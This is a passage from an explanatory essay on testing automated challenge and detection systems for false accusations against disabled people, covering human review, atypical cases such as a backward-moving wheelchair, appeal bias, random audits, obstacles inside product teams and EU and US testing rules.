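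The tester also needs volunteers to play people who understand the warning and refuse to comply. If a Spanish warning lowers the false accusation rate and the system still catches these volunteers, the change has not made the system less secure.

### Testing the people at the end of the sequence

When a person reviews the software's flags, the tester should measure the false accusation rate after that review. This rate is the share of innocent people the software flags, multiplied by the share of those flags the reviewer upholds.

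Suppose the software flags 2% of innocent hearing people and 90% of innocent deaf people, and reviewers uphold 30% of the flags in each group. The false accusation rates are then 0.6% and 27%. Review lowers both rates, but innocent deaf people are still 45 times as likely to be accused. To match the 0.6% rate, reviewers would have to dismiss 99.3% of the flags on innocent deaf people, and they could hardly do that without some evidence of why each person had not responded.

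A realistic test would mix recordings of innocent volunteers into the reviewers' ordinary work without telling them which cases are real, because people take more care when they know someone is checking them. The tester could also vary the log, so that half the reviewers read only that the camera gave three warnings, while the rest also read that the person never reacted to a sound. In Taylor's simulator experiment, one added detail from a dispatcher changed how often officers fired, which suggests that such a difference could matter a great deal.

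The test should run the whole sequence, including the guard's arrival and the appeal form, but any call to the police should go to someone playing the dispatcher. A camera that performs well with one warning can still fail at the third, when most people able to comply have already left.

### A wheelchair that moves backwards

Adding more people from a group helps little if they all behave alike. In 2015 Treviranus tested machine-learning models that guide automated vehicles through intersections, using the case of a friend who propels her wheelchair backwards, effectively but very erratically. Every model would have driven on and run her over. The developers advised Treviranus to come back when the models had been trained on more data about people in wheelchairs. When Treviranus tested them again, after training on a great deal of this data, they would have run the friend over "with greater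 confidence". According to Treviranus, the data had made the models more certain that people in wheelchairs move forward.

The short account omits the models' names, how many there were and any figures, so nobody can repeat the test. Something besides the data may also have changed between the two rounds. *Addressing Disability and Ableist Bias in AVs*, by the American disability rights group DREDF, retells what appears to be the same test. It describes the input as "visual captures", so presumably no vehicle drove at anyone, and adds that the system failed to recognise the friend as a person. DREDF fairly calls this kind of evidence anecdotal.

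The mechanism is still plausible. Suppose one wheelchair user in a thousand moves backwards. A model that always predicts forward movement would be right about 99.9% of wheelchair users, and each new batch of typical data would increase its confidence. A test with 300 wheelchair users would have only a 26% chance of including anyone who moves backwards. The system could therefore have a very low error rate for wheelchair users and still be dangerous every time it encountered someone who moves backwards.

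This is not a case of false accusation, because the vehicle was predicting movement and had not issued a challenge. But the same unusual movement does lead people to misjudge intent. Treviranus (2017), in *Start your machine learning engines and race to the edge!*, describes Adam, a friend with cerebral palsy who pushes himself backwards in his wheelchair with his feet, faster than most pedestrians walk. At intersections, a well-meaning stranger may doubt his competence or sobriety, grab the wheelchair and push him back onto the pavement. Cerebral palsy also affects his speech, which makes it harder for him to explain what he was doing.

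Testers therefore need to look for unusual cases deliberately instead of waiting for them to appear in a random sample. In 2017 Treviranus announced a contest in which universities and colleges would write secret tests of atypical situations. Secrecy is useful because a developer who knows the test can train on it. The resulting system would recognise one backward-moving wheelchair but still fail on the next unusual case.

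### Appeals, reversals and incident reports

No trial covers every situation, so an operator has to keep checking for false accusations after release. The obvious sources of evidence are appeals, reversed decisions, and outside reports of harm, but all three tend to undercount people who could not answer the challenge.

An appeal is a response to a message, so the person has to receive the notice, understand it, and be able and willing to reply. Whatever stopped them from answering the first message may well stop them from appealing too. Complaints about a product can fail for the same reason. In *Accessibility people, you go work on that thing of yours over there*, a data scientist says that people with speech disabilities probably cannot use a product that requires conversation, and "will definitely not be able to surface feedback" about it.

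Counts of successful appeals can misrepresent how often different groups are falsely accused. Suppose a system wrongly accuses 100 people who can easily respond and 100 who cannot. Sixty people in the first group and ten in the second appeal, and all of them win. The operator's records would show six times as many errors for the first group, even though the system made 100 errors in each. Retraining the system on those reversals would mostly correct mistakes about the people who were already better able to defend themselves.

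The remedy is to check a random sample of accusations, whether or not anyone appealed. Michigan eventually reversed 85% of the unappealed findings its computer had made. A random sample of 300 would probably have come within about four percentage points of that figure, and the agency could have drawn one in the first few months. The checkers should contact people differently from the original challenge, for instance by phoning someone who did not answer a letter, or they will fail to reach the same people again.

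Public incident reports provide even less evidence. In November 2026 the AI Incident Database had only a handful of entries linked to its general label for disabled people, and none of their summaries described someone who had failed to answer a challenge. Several came to light through organisations with lawyers or analysts. A coalition of 15 human rights groups took legal action over a French algorithm that scores people for welfare fraud, alleging that it discriminates against disabled people and single mothers. The American Civil Liberties Union analysed data from a Pennsylvania county's child-welfare tool and found higher risk scores for households with disabled residents. A person misjudged by a camera or questionnaire rarely has that kind of help. The list of 79 incidents that Venkatasubramanian and colleagues collected is better, but it doesn't show how often such incidents occur.

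### Why product teams skip the tests

None of these tests requires difficult mathematics, so there must be other reasons they are missing. *Accessibility people, you go work on that thing of yours over there* gives the best account of those reasons and draws on interviews with 25 people who work on AI at one large technology company. The paper does not name the company, but its researchers worked there, and five of the six list Google as their employer.

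Teams often hadn't thought to test for disability. A safety analyst said that teams tested for gender, race and religion, but that disability "was never a focus area". Another team, which was building software to detect people in images, had compared its results by gender, skin tone and age. When another analyst asked whether it had done the same for disabled people, the team seemed confused. A researcher who proposed adding disability to test plans said that teams usually ignored the idea or crossed it off, sometimes citing a lack of resources.

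When teams did include disabled people, they included very few. One manager's team aimed for 10% of participants to have a disability of any kind, which means two people in a study of 20. If neither had trouble, the failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 78%, by the arithmetic above. The company's standard recruitment form had only three questions about disability, so it did little to help teams find people with a particular condition, such as a limb difference.

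Rules meant to protect disabled people also kept the company from learning how its internal IT support served them. One researcher wanted to study how users of assistive technology dealt with that support. Protecting participants' health information is a good reason for a review, but approval took so long that the team had moved on to other priorities, and the study never happened.

Money and responsibility were also obstacles. A product may combine one team's model, another's app and a third's hardware, and each team can reasonably say the fault lies elsewhere. One manager, who compared an accessibility problem to a "hot potato", took on the work informally for six months until the company found more resources for it. Volunteers, including a group of disabled employees, did some of the testing and collected feedback.

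The participants all worked at one company, usually with one person from each team, and some invitations went to groups interested in accessibility, so the sample may lean towards people who were already frustrated. The company also makes general AI products. A small firm that sells exam monitoring or security cameras may have fewer specialists and less money, but it also has fewer teams for a problem to get lost between.

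### Legal duties to test

The European Union has the clearest requirement, but it is not yet in force for these systems. The EU's AI Act classes certain uses of AI as high-risk. The relevant part of the Act, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 9*, requires providers to test high-risk systems "against prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" before selling them or putting them into service. Setting the threshold in advance is valuable because it stops a company from running a test and then deciding that whatever rate it found is acceptable. But the Act doesn't prescribe a false accusation rate for deaf people or a minimum sample. It requires providers to consider effects on vulnerable groups, and lets providers make much of the choice of test.

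The list of high-risk uses in *AI Act Documents* includes software that monitors students for prohibited behaviour during tests and systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim essential benefits. The list excludes face checks used only to confirm that someone is who they claim to be, and it does not mention website bot checks. A system of fixed rules like MiDAS might also fall outside the Act, because the preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people.

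These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July:

| Systems | Date |
|---|---|
| Listed high-risk uses, including exam monitoring | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws cover | 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems meant for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

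Other high-risk systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until someone significantly changes their design. A company could therefore sell an exam monitor to private colleges in 2027 and never have to meet the testing rule, as long as the design stays largely the same.

The July regulation also makes it easier to test systems for bias related to disability. EU law gives health information special protection, which gives companies a reason, or an excuse, not to collect it. The new Article 4a lets them use this information to detect and correct bias when strictly necessary, provided they follow set safeguards. The permission also covers systems outside the high-risk category, but the European Union states that for those systems the permission "does not create any obligation" to look for bias.

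The United States appears to have no general law requiring tests like these. The Americans with Disabilities Act, which has applied to state and local governments since 1992, lets people challenge discrimination but does not require an agency to measure error rates before using a system. In April 2025 a White House budget office memo gave federal agencies a year to adopt safeguards for high-impact AI, including testing before use and monitoring afterwards. The memo does not bind private companies or state bodies such as Michigan's unemployment agency. Since July 2023 New York City has enforced a law requiring yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools. Those audits must compare results by sex and by race or ethnicity, but they are not required to do so by disability.
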